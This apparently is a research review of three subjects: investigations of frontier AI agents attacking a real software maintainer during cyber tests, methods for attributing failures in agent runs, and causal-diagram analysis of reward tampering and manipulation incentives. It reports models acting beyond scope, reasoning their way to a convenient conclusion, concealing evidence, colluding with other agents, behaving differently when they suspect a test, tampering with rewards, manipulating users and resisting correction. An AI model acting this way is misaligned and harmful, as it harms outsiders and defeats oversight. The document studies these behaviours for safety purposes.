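The information in the summary had not changed Mythos 5's behaviour, but an explicit prohibition did. When the investigators added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack these people and to undo what it had already done, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs. That is still a lot for an unambiguous order, although the sample is small and compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

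The clarifications may have had some effect that the experiment couldn't detect. If they had cut the odds of attacking from 1,000 to 1 to 50 to 1, the chance of seeing 25 attacks in 25 runs would still have been about 61%. A factor's effect is hard to measure when nearly all runs fail or almost none do.

Circular analysis is less of a concern here because two of the investigators' choices favoured finding an effect, and they found none. They started from the worst run they had, which would normally make any edit look helpful, and they based some of the clarifications on the reasons Mythos 5 itself gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The comparison with other models is less secure, because those models were continuing an attack that Mythos 5 had planned.

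Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and Sol all frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause real harm. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. The gap between answers and actions partly depends on the question. When the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### Reasons that all point one way

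When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often said no and gave reasons. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of reason that they judged clearly invalid. The most common, found in 90% of the answers, was that the maintainer must be an AI planted by the test's designers because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But many human programmers use such assistants and keep the same file. Another argument was that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a fair test would never require attacking one. This assumes that the attack was part of the test.

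Every invalid reason the investigators found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. It also gave more of them as the attack went on. To check whether it was just learning more about its situation, the investigators had Opus 5 assess what the tools had returned in 25 runs. That evidence counted against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

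They call this pattern motivated reasoning, meaning that a convenient conclusion shapes how the model reads the evidence. Anthropic had reached a similar view in September from four other incidents, in which its models broke into real systems during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. When it showed individual tool results from one of these runs to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely than the original agent to read them as signs of a real system. This suggests that the original agent could have interpreted the evidence correctly. However, it had been told that it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation, and the fresh copies saw the results without that context.

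### How common is the behaviour?

One replayed run can't show whether an agent would behave the same way in other situations. The institute therefore had Petri simulate 100 different cyber challenges, each starting from a summary of failed attempts, and recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The investigators also read the models' reasoning to see why they didn't try this in the other runs.

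| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
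| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two 0% rates mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it found no workable route, so it might attack if there were an easier one. The 8% rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because the model ran out of room for its transcript in 153 of 200 runs. Astra's rate is the hardest to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

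Anthropic built its own simulated challenge, modelled on one of the other incidents, that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The rate for the two newer models is at least 30 times the rate the institute found. The challenges differ in several ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters, but Mythos 5 was the worst in both sets of tests.

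### What the two investigations disagree about

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside the institute's report. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, summarises its finding about the model as severe overreach and dishonesty. The dishonesty sets this incident apart from the four that Anthropic had examined in September. The July agents concealed evidence and coordinated with other agents, whereas Anthropic found no attempt to do either in the earlier four.

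According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree over whether the newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. The institute says it can't confidently credit better alignment, since the newer models recognised its scenarios as alignment tests far more often than Mythos 5 did. In Anthropic's September work, adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced biased reasoning on a test that the training had not included. This is some evidence that training is one cause, but the test measured reasoning, and a model could reason more fairly and still behave differently when it suspects a test.

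### What can a replay show about motive?

The simplest explanation for the attack is that Mythos 5 believed its target was part of the exercise. Anthropic gave this explanation for its own incidents in July 2026 because the models' reasoning kept referring to a simulation. In September it withdrew the claim, saying it should not have inferred Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said.

The replays are evidence against an honest mistake of this kind. If the model had attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real, it should have stopped when given that evidence. Its answers show that it could use the new information. Anthropic's replays of the incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package gave a similar result. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its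 actions. It did stop when the evidence was unambiguous.

The model's answer to a direct question does not establish that it knew during the run that it was harming someone and didn't care. The question draws attention to the maintainer, and nothing in the run may have done so while the model was working on its attack. In the replays of the July run, only 11% to 57% of the transcripts in which a model attacked, depending on the model, contain explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The institute suggests that training to avoid harm may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, in which case the model's answer and its action would not come from a single belief.

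The edited summaries also still contained a ranked list of next steps, with the malicious code near the top. Mythos 5 may have continued partly because it was following a plan that looked like its own. This can't be the whole explanation, since it often started such attacks in the 100 simulated challenges when none was already under way. But the plan could explain why 16 clarifications changed so little. The investigators could test this by deleting the plan and leaving the facts unchanged.

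Both organisations think that the models were trying to complete their tasks and found no sign of another goal. One result does not fit this explanation well, because Mythos 5 attacked even when a clarification in the summary stated that the attack would not lead to the hidden data. Either it did not believe the clarification, which would match its growing tendency to say that the attack was useful, or its persistence had little to do with whether the attack would work. The propensity study left the same question open, because efficacy had so little effect there.

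Replays can correct explanations of an agent's motives that rest on a single run. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model broke into outside systems and stopped immediately when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued the attack in most of the new runs, so the original run was weak evidence that it would not knowingly harm real people. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often.

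## Which step of a failed run caused the failure?

Suppose the shop's agent misreads the bug report at step 4, edits the wrong file at step 12 and deletes the failing test at step 31. The developer could write clearer bug reports or make the tests read-only. The better fix depends on which step caused the failure.

Failure attribution means identifying the step responsible for a failed run or, when several agents work together, the responsible agent. Researchers usually look for the decisive error, which is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Let τ[*t* ← *s′*] be the run that results when a correct step *s′* replaces step *t* and the agent continues from there. The decisive error is then

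$$t^* = \min\{\,t : s_t \text{ is a mistake and } \tau[t \leftarrow s'] \text{ succeeds}\,\}$$

This definition is a counterfactual about one particular run. It also treats success after the correction as yes-or-no, although an agent that chooses its actions partly at random may succeed in some continuations and fail in others.

### Reading the transcript

Shaokun Zhang and others published the Who&When benchmark in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents, and people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each. Zhang's team tested three ways of using a language model to identify the agent and step. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole transcript and picks an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the first one it judges decisive. In binary search, it picks the half of the transcript that it judges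 to contain the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step remains. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent but only 14.2% for the step.

A larger benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, has 12,326 failed runs. Each one replays the beginning of a successful run exactly, has an error planted at the next step and then continues to failure, so the benchmark doesn't need annotators to locate the error.

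*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reran the three original methods with 2026 models and compared them with its own system, DeFA. DeFA has a language model link each step to the earlier steps whose results it used. It then marks suspicious steps and traces which later steps adopted or corrected each error. A final judge chooses the decisive error from this network. In one run, the task was to count the films that appeared in two top-ten lists. The web agent retrieved the right table at step 12, but another agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, so the count given at step 19 was wrong. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the decisive error.

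| Accuracy with the model GLM-5.2 (%) | Who&When: agent | Who&When: exact step | Who&When: within three steps | Pro: agent | Pro: exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |
| Step by step | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 | 66.3 | 69.0 |
| Binary search | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 | 60.7 | 64.3 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 | 85.4 | 80.3 |

The results for Pro come from 300 of its text runs. The all-at-once method gets within three steps of the marked error almost as often as DeFA, so DeFA's advantage is mostly in identifying the exact step. Getting within three steps is a generous standard, because in a seven-step run, choosing the middle step always meets it. In Who&When's longest runs, which have 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the exact step only 17.2% of the time. Coding agents often produce transcripts of that length.

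The higher scores on Pro may partly reflect how its creators made the failures. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads only the words of one step at a time, without the task or any other step, so it can't check whether a step contradicts an earlier one. It still picked the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, a text-game agent, and in 95.2% of another agent's 3,276 runs. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 read the whole ALFAgent transcripts and scored between 56% and 59%.

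ALFAgent's runs reveal the planted error in a second way. In 310 of the 311, the steps include the agent's written reasoning up to the error and none after it. Xu and Gao fine-tuned small models on the benchmark's labels. These models scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. DeFA uses models that weren't trained on these labels, so the missing reasoning probably doesn't explain its score. But it casts doubt on high scores from judges trained on the same kind of planted error. *AgenTracer* describes a small model that was trained partly on planted faults and beat much larger models by up to 18 points, but it was tested on Who&When, where the failures arose naturally.

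Planted errors can also change which method looks best. On a benchmark with both planted and natural errors, a one-step classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of them. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 is therefore the better of the two for debugging natural failures, even though their overall scores are the same.

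The human labels in Who&When are uncertain too. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of its runs in *DoVer* and found the label doubtful in 14, some for more than one reason. In nine, the agents had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, one agent had given a bad instruction and another had carried it out badly, so blaming either alone made little sense. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5 agreed with the labels on 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones, so low scores partly reflect disagreement about which step caused the failure.

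The transcripts may also omit information needed for debugging. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues) criticizes earlier benchmarks for recording only what the agents wrote, not the inputs and context they received. Without those, a debugger may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored an instruction or never saw it.

### Labels that also fit successful runs

Many researchers sort failures into types instead of looking for a single step. Huo and colleagues describe one study of 120 transcripts that found incoherent reasoning, ignored tool results and endlessly repeated actions. Another study, of 10,000 transcripts, looked at agents that depart from their plans and found that a poor plan did more harm than no plan. The best-known taxonomy for teams of agents is MAST, which has 14 failure modes derived from 150 transcripts. The collection of transcripts has since grown to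 more than 1,600.

Such lists help developers decide what to monitor, but they don't establish causes. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that, by MAST's own account, failures to verify results "appear frequently even in successful runs". Suppose the shop's developer finds that her agent never ran the full set of tests in 70 of 100 failed runs and in 65 of 100 successful ones. A judge who reads only the failed runs cannot see that the omission is almost as common in successful runs, and might mistake it for the main cause of failure.

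A large difference between failed and successful runs would be better evidence, but not proof, because a confounder such as the difficulty of the bug could cause both the omission and the failure.

The mix of tasks in a benchmark can by itself produce a misleading pattern. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 24,000 runs from a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads. Among the runs they could classify, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through an online service's response, and the rest through local files, memory or tool descriptions. That share is close to the 84.6% of tasks that delivered the attack through a service response. After adjustment for the type of attack and of harmful behaviour, service responses multiplied the odds of success by 1.15, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show which route is more dangerous.

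### Changing a step and continuing the run

The direct way to test a suspected step is to change it. Ma and colleagues do this with DoVer, short for "do, then verify". They worked mainly with Magentic-One, a team of agents in which an orchestrator plans the work and sends instructions to the others, such as a web-browsing agent.

DoVer splits a failed run into attempts wherever the orchestrator made a new plan. For each attempt, a language model guesses which step went wrong and rewrites the orchestrator's plan or instruction at that point. DoVer then restores a checkpoint saved during the original run, inserts the edit and lets the agents continue. It runs each edit three times.

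On the tasks from Who&When, 17.6% of the edited runs succeeded, compared with 27.5% on a set of easier tasks and 49.0% on mathematics problems with a different agent team. For comparison, the researchers had a model criticise the finished run and revise the answer, or let the agent team work for one more round after the criticism. Neither approach made any of 26 failed runs succeed.

Ma and colleagues treat a guess as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. They treat it as refuted if the agents usually carry out the edit but get little or no closer to the solution. If the agents don't follow the edit, the result is usually inconclusive. Of 99 attempts at one group of Who&When tasks, DoVer validated the guess in 16, partly validated it in 5 and refuted it in 21. The other 57 were inconclusive.

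In one refuted case, the model had blamed the web agent for failing to find a file that the agent had already opened. The edit told the agent to open the file again, which it did, and the run still failed. However, a clumsy repair of the right step would also fail, so a refutation is reliable only if the edit was good. Several of the inconclusive cases arose because the web agent could not jump to the bottom of a page or read PDF files. After the researchers fixed both problems, DoVer could rescue three of these cases. The useful explanation for these failures was that the agent lacked a tool, and blaming a particular step would not have revealed this.

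Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test nearly every step instead of one suspect per attempt. For each step $s_i$, a language model writes *K* small corrections, usually three. The step's Causal Responsibility Score is

$$\mathrm{CRS}(s_i) = \max_{k \le K}\; \mathbb{1}\big[\tau[i \leftarrow s_i'^{(k)}] \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

which is 1 if any of the corrections rescues the run and 0 otherwise. When several do, CausalFlow keeps the one that changes the step least, measured by

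$$\frac{m}{L}\left(1-\frac{|x|-|y|}{2L}\right)$$

where |*x*| and |*y*| are the lengths of the original and corrected steps in tokens, *L* is the larger of the two, and *m* counts the tokens that match in the same position. (One word inserted at the beginning shifts all the others, so even a tiny edit can score badly.)

CausalFlow repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs, or 42.7%, on four benchmarks. But the researchers re-executed the repaired run only for the 201 repairs to programming problems. For the other 354, in school mathematics and two kinds of web research, a language model predicted whether the repaired run would succeed. The researchers checked 30 repairs from each web benchmark by hand, and about nine in ten of those they could judge were correct.

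On the programming problems, CausalFlow repaired 41.2% of the failures. A simpler method, in which the model criticises and rewrites its whole program, repaired 80.3% without identifying any step. A developer who only wants working code may therefore not need attribution. The argument for CausalFlow is that its smaller edits show where the problem was, but this holds only if a rescue identifies the faulty step.

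### What does a rescue prove?

Replacing the last step of a run with the right answer always makes the run succeed, whatever went wrong earlier. In the shop example, the run would succeed if the developer replaced the deletion at step 31 with a complete fix for the discount bug, even though the agent had misread the report at step 4.

CausalFlow excludes the last step when it scores single steps, but a correction can still supply the answer one step earlier. CausalFlow gives the right answer to the model that writes the corrections and instructs it not to use the answer directly. When the researchers removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 62.6% to 41.4% on one of the web benchmarks and rose slightly on the programming problems. Some of the successful corrections in web research may therefore have come from the answer rather than from a better version of the step.

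Choosing the earliest step whose correction makes the run succeed creates the same difficulty at the start of the run. If the developer replaces step 1 with a note that identifies the line of code containing the bug, the agent will probably succeed, even if its original first step was sensible. A fair correction uses only what the agent could have known at that point. Someone also has to judge independently whether the original step was a mistake, because the outcome of the new run doesn't show this.

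A failed run may not have one decisive step. Ma and colleagues found that several different edits could each rescue the same run. Conversely, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) notes that changing one step at a time misses failures to which several steps contribute jointly. If the agent misreads the report and also edits the wrong file for an unrelated reason, correcting either mistake alone may not rescue the run, so neither would be identified as a cause.

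Chance is the most basic problem. Suppose the developer restores the run just before step 12 and lets the agent continue 20 times without changing anything. It succeeds in 6 of the 20. She then corrects step 12, and the agent succeeds in 11 of 20. The success rate has risen by 25 percentage points, from 30% to 55%. The standard error of this difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{20} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{20}} \approx 0.15$$

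so the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +55 points. It includes zero, and the correction may have done nothing. If the true rates are 30% and 55%, she would need nearly 60 continuations of each kind for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

A few successes after an edit are weak evidence that the edit helped. If an unchanged run succeeds 30% of the time, a useless edit has a 22% chance of succeeding in at least two of three runs, which is DoVer's standard for validation. It has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three, which is enough for a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 when the agent's continuation is random. Testing more corrections makes this worse, because each additional correction can raise the score but not lower it. The remedy is to compare the edited runs with unchanged continuations from the same point.

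### Redrawing a step instead of repairing it

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, avoids writing corrections. The method keeps everything before step *k* as it was and has the same model choose step *k* again. It lets the run continue and repeats this many times. For a run that failed, the effect of step *k* is

$$\text{effect}_k = 1 - P(\text{failure} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{redraw } k))$$

Each effect comes with a confidence interval. The software can also force a particular action, replace what a tool returned, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on.

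In the shop, redrawing the last four steps of a run might give these results:

| Step that the agent chooses again | Failures in 20 continuations | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the test's error message | 9 | 0.55 |
| Deciding to remove the test | 10 | 0.50 |
| Running the delete command | 20 | 0 |
| Writing the closing message | 20 | 0 |

Redoing the step where the agent reads the error message has the largest effect, but only because the agent then also redoes its later decision to remove the test. Shah therefore blames the latest step whose confidence interval still excludes zero, which here is that decision. This "point of commitment" is the last step at which choosing again could save the run.

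The answer can depend on how many continuations the developer runs. Suppose the agent has a 5% chance of backing out when it is about to run the delete command. There is a 36% chance that it never backs out in 20 continuations. In 400, it would back out about 20 times, and applying the rule would then identify the command as the cause instead of the decision.

Redrawing also misses mistakes that the agent always makes. If the agent misreads a certain folder name every time, redrawing the step changes nothing, so the step's effect is zero. To find such a mistake, the developer has to change what the agent sees, for example by renaming the folder.

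For steps that cause a failure together, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. Let *v*(*S*) be the probability of failure when the steps in the set *S* stay as they were and the agent chooses all others again. For a run with *n* steps, the share of step *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

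The Shapley value of step *i* is the average increase in the probability of failure from holding that step fixed, over all the orders in which one could fix the steps.

Shah tested this on an artificial run that fails only if its first two steps both go wrong. The published total implies that each step goes wrong in 30% of redraws. The probability of failure is then 0.09 if neither step is fixed, 0.30 if one is, and 1 if both are. Each step's share is

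$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.30 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.30) = 0.455$$

The program estimated effects of 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second, and about zero for an irrelevant third step. Redrawing one step at a time would instead give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second. These add up to far more than the total effect of 0.91 because redrawing the first step also redraws the second.

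A 40-step run has about a trillion possible sets *S*, so the program samples some of the orders instead of calculating them all. Fixing a later step while redrawing an earlier one can create runs that make no sense, such as one where the agent edits a file it never created. Shah checked the method only on artificial runs with a known cause and used imitation tools for the demonstrations, so we don't yet know how well the method works on real failures.

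### Is the restored run the same run?

Every method that continues a run from the middle needs to restore the state at that point correctly. Déletang and colleagues could do this because their simulator controlled all the randomness. The state of a coding agent's run also includes running programs, open connections and data in memory, which a copy of the files does not capture.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce proposed a reporting standard in November 2026. Under it, anyone who claims that something in an agent's history caused a failure should restore a point in the run, change only that part of the history, and let the same agent continue. They should also publish a "replay certificate", which states how often an unchanged restored run matched a reference run. The standard also accepts attribution without a new intervention for each run if the method has proved accurate on cases tested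 by intervention.

A tester can make four useful changes to a history: correct earlier mistakes, keep the same words but attribute them to someone else, replace the history with harmless text of equal length, or insert an error. Changing the attribution can matter a great deal. In one experiment, models openly corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the identical words were attributed to another source instead of their own earlier thoughts.

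An edited history can also fail to match the agent's environment. If the agent has already deleted the test and the developer edits the history to say it left the test alone, the test will still be missing from the files. The developer would then have to go back to a point before the deletion or restore the test as well.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether restoring a saved state can go wrong unnoticed. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random, and replaced the language model with a fixed script so that any difference had to come from the environment. The restored copies matched the saved states byte for byte, but their continuations differed from the live run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time.

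The environment took its random numbers from a long sequence, but the saved state did not record the live run's position in that sequence, so a restored copy started from the beginning. When the researchers saved and restored this position too, all 24 continuations matched the live run.

Only a comparison with a separate reference run revealed the error. Comparing five copies of each state with one another would have missed it, because all five restarted the sequence at the same place and so always matched. Checking the final result would also have missed it, because the script retried each failed call until it worked, so the result never differed. In another environment, the program kept using an old database in memory and silently ignored the restored files.

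The tester has to reproduce a run's random events to say what would have happened in that particular run, but can use new random events to compare success rates, as long as they are independent across continuations. If 20 continuations all restart the random sequence at the same place, they may share the same tool failures and provide much less evidence than 20 independent runs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether mistakes in handling random events change the behaviour of a real language-model agent.

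They argue that existing methods, including DoVer, CausalFlow and Causal Agent Replay, do not report the certificate their claims require. Shah's method does include a measure of how often a replayed agent repeats its original actions, but the paper gives no figures for it.

Exact replay may be impossible with a model that runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests with the same random seed to one such model, and none of four comparable responses matched the original. On a system they controlled, all 34 responses matched. Four responses from one service are a small sample, but Shah also notes that hosted models can vary even with random sampling off, because the servers' calculations depend on how many requests they process together.

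The developer who uses a hosted model therefore has to run many continuations with and without the change and compare their success rates. She also has to check that restored runs succeed about as often as live ones. At 60 continuations of each kind, testing all 40 steps of a run would take 4,800 continuations, so she would first have a model read the transcript and suggest which steps to test. In 83.2% of the Who&When runs, DeFA's shortlist included the step that the annotators blamed. In the rest, she would miss that step even if she replayed every step on the list.

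## Can harmful incentives be found before an agent is trained?

Before training an agent, its designers know what they will reward and roughly what the agent will be able to influence. From this, they can work out which parts of the world the agent would gain by changing, without needing a failed run to replay.

A causal influence diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node. Square decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, diamond-shaped utility nodes for what its training maximises, and round chance nodes for everything else. A solid arrow into a chance or utility node shows a possible influence on that node. A dotted arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it decides.

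### Two kinds of incentive

*Agent Incentives* (2021), by Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and others, defines two incentives for a diagram with one decision *D* and a utility *U*.

A variable *X* has a response incentive if every optimal policy would sometimes decide differently after a change to *X*. The test for one starts by deleting every dotted arrow whose source gives no further information about the utility once the agent knows its own decision *D* and its other observations. A response incentive on *X* is possible only if a path along the remaining arrows leads from *X* to *D*.

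There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if the agent can affect its utility by means of *X*. Suppose the agent observes *o* and decides optimally. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility it would get if it kept that decision but *X* took the value it would have had after another decision *d*. The incentive exists if, for some *d*,

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}[U \mid o]$$

The graphical test for an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* is whether a path runs from the agent's decision *D* through *X* to its utility *U*. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of Mr Jones, who cares about his grass and would like to control the weather. No path leads from his decision to the weather, so he has no instrumental control incentive on it.

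Both tests are better at ruling out incentives than at proving them. There can be no incentive without a path, whatever the numbers are. A path shows only that some set of numbers would create an incentive, and the real numbers may not. For example, a diagram can have an arrow from posts to opinions even if readers never change their minds.

### A recommender that changes its users' opinions

Suppose a social media company trains a recommender to choose posts that attract clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

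- from the user's original opinions to the company's model of those opinions, and to the user's opinions after reading
- from the model to the choice of posts (dotted, because the recommender sees the model when it decides)
- from the choice of posts to the user's opinions after reading, and to clicks
- from the user's opinions after reading to clicks

The path from posts through later opinions to clicks passes the control test, so the recommender may have an incentive to change what its users think. It may also have a response incentive on their original opinions, because the model carries useful information about those opinions to the decision.

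Suppose provocative posts shift users' opinions and moderate ones do not, with these invented click rates:

| Clicks per 100 posts shown | Original opinions | Shifted opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate posts | 30 | 15 |
| Provocative posts | 20 | 40 |

Moderate posts get 30 clicks. Provocative posts get 40 because users' opinions shift before they click, so the optimal recommender shows provocative posts. If it showed the same posts but opinions didn't shift, it would get only 20 clicks. Its utility therefore depends on the shift, as the definition requires.

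The proposed remedy is to reward the recommender for the clicks predicted from users' original opinions. In the new diagram, arrows run from the posts and the model of original opinions to the utility, but none runs there from later opinions, so the control incentive disappears. Moderate posts now earn 30 and provocative ones 20, whatever happens to users' opinions afterwards. The recommender still has an incentive to tailor posts to each user's original opinions. Its posts may still change opinions as a side effect, but this doesn't increase its reward.

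*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on simulated users' approval. As their reward rose, the models learned to manipulate particular users in ways that standard evaluations may not detect.

### Three ways to tamper with a reward

Reward modelling does not settle whether an agent would interfere with the process that computes its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams to look for designs that remove the incentive to interfere.

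The shop's coding agent might edit the program that scores its work, which is tampering with the reward function. It might forge the developer's ratings, which is tampering with the feedback that trains the function. It might also falsify the test report that the scoring program reads, which is tampering with the function's inputs. (The paper treats feedback tampering as a form of reward-function tampering, but it has a separate remedy.)

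Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step *t* and $\Theta_t$ the reward function in force at that step. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of $R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, so one path to reward runs from its action through $\Theta_t$. The first remedy is to have the agent score its plans with the function in force at the time *k* when it decides:

$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

If an agent scores its plans with its current reward function, editing that function doesn't by itself raise a plan's score. But if the agent takes into account that a later reward function will change its later actions, it has an incentive to keep the current one, even when the developer wants to correct a mistake. A second version of the agent plans as though its current function would control all its future actions. This version has no incentive to resist correction, but it also has no incentive to protect the function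 from accidental damage.

Everitt and colleagues recommend that an agent learn from feedback through a process whose expected result it cannot influence. In direct learning, the agent treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's feedback as evidence about it. In the counterfactual version, the agent predicts which reward function the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and maximises that function.

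They illustrate these designs in a grid world where an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the reward function if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on two tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

| Design | What an optimal agent does |
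|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Current function, allowing for later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current function, ignoring later changes | Passes the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| Counterfactual function | Predicts that the user would have asked for diamonds, and collects them |

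Direct learning requires designers to specify how feedback relates to what the user wants. If they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction or trust feedback that it has corrupted. The counterfactual version doesn't require designers to specify this, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. Both methods can require a lot of computation, and both leave the agent with an incentive to gather information, which could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

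One remedy for input tampering is to base the reward on the whole history of actions and observations, as in the 2018 reward modelling agenda's argument that a suitable reward function exists. But if the function rewards only one fixed policy, it would usually be easier to program that policy directly. The other remedy is to reward the agent's own estimate of the state of the world. An agent that tapes pictures of diamonds over its camera can still represent them as pictures, so it gets no reward. However, the reward function must interpret the agent's internal representation correctly. If further training changed how the agent encodes its beliefs, the same reward function could start to encourage the opposite behaviour.

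These results depend on assumptions that are easy to miss, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might gain by changing it to convince them that the agent will cooperate.

A system can also distort its feedback without an incentive to do so. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, built a small language model whose better answers to certain prompts tended to contain the word "AI". GPT-4.1 then compared pairs of the model's answers. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Training the model on these preferences raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19.4% to 100%. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

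The preference data existed before this training began, and the model was not rewarded for influencing it. A control test on the training stage would therefore have found no incentive to skew the data, yet the skewed data still produced the bias. The researchers deliberately created the link between quality and the word, so the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often.

### Is there an agent in the diagram?

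A designer who overlooks a decision node may miss an incentive. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments for finding these nodes by checking whether a system adapts when the effects of its actions change.

In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right. It slips on ice and ends up on the other side 25% of the time. There is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right finds the cheese with probability

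$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left with probability 0.30. If experimenters put the cheese on the left 90% of the time, or make the mouse slip 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches is adapting to the consequences of its actions, so its choice belongs in a decision node.

The experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants by making its chance of getting cheese independent of where it ends up. If it then stops adapting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese.

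A thermostat fails this test because it would behave the same way if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Likewise, most policies learned by reinforcement learning stay the same after training, but the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment. Testing for this kind of agency may therefore require retraining the system under changed conditions, which takes far more work than moving a pill in a maze.

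Kenton and colleagues found a gap in the remedy for the recommender by asking how each part of the diagram would respond to such changes. If the company trains its click predictor on past users, the data may include people whose opinions shifted before they clicked. In the invented example, the predictor could then predict 40 clicks for provocative posts instead of 20. The recommender would again favour them, and its policy would adapt to how easily posts change people's minds. The remedy's diagram would look the same for this predictor as for one that holds opinions fixed.

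A second mistake is to draw only the critic as an agent in an actor-critic system, where the critic estimates the reward for each action and the actor uses those estimates to choose actions. The control test then finds no incentive to influence the world, because the critic's utility is the accuracy of its estimates. But the actor and critic together steer the world towards reward, and a diagram that treats them as a single agent reveals this incentive.

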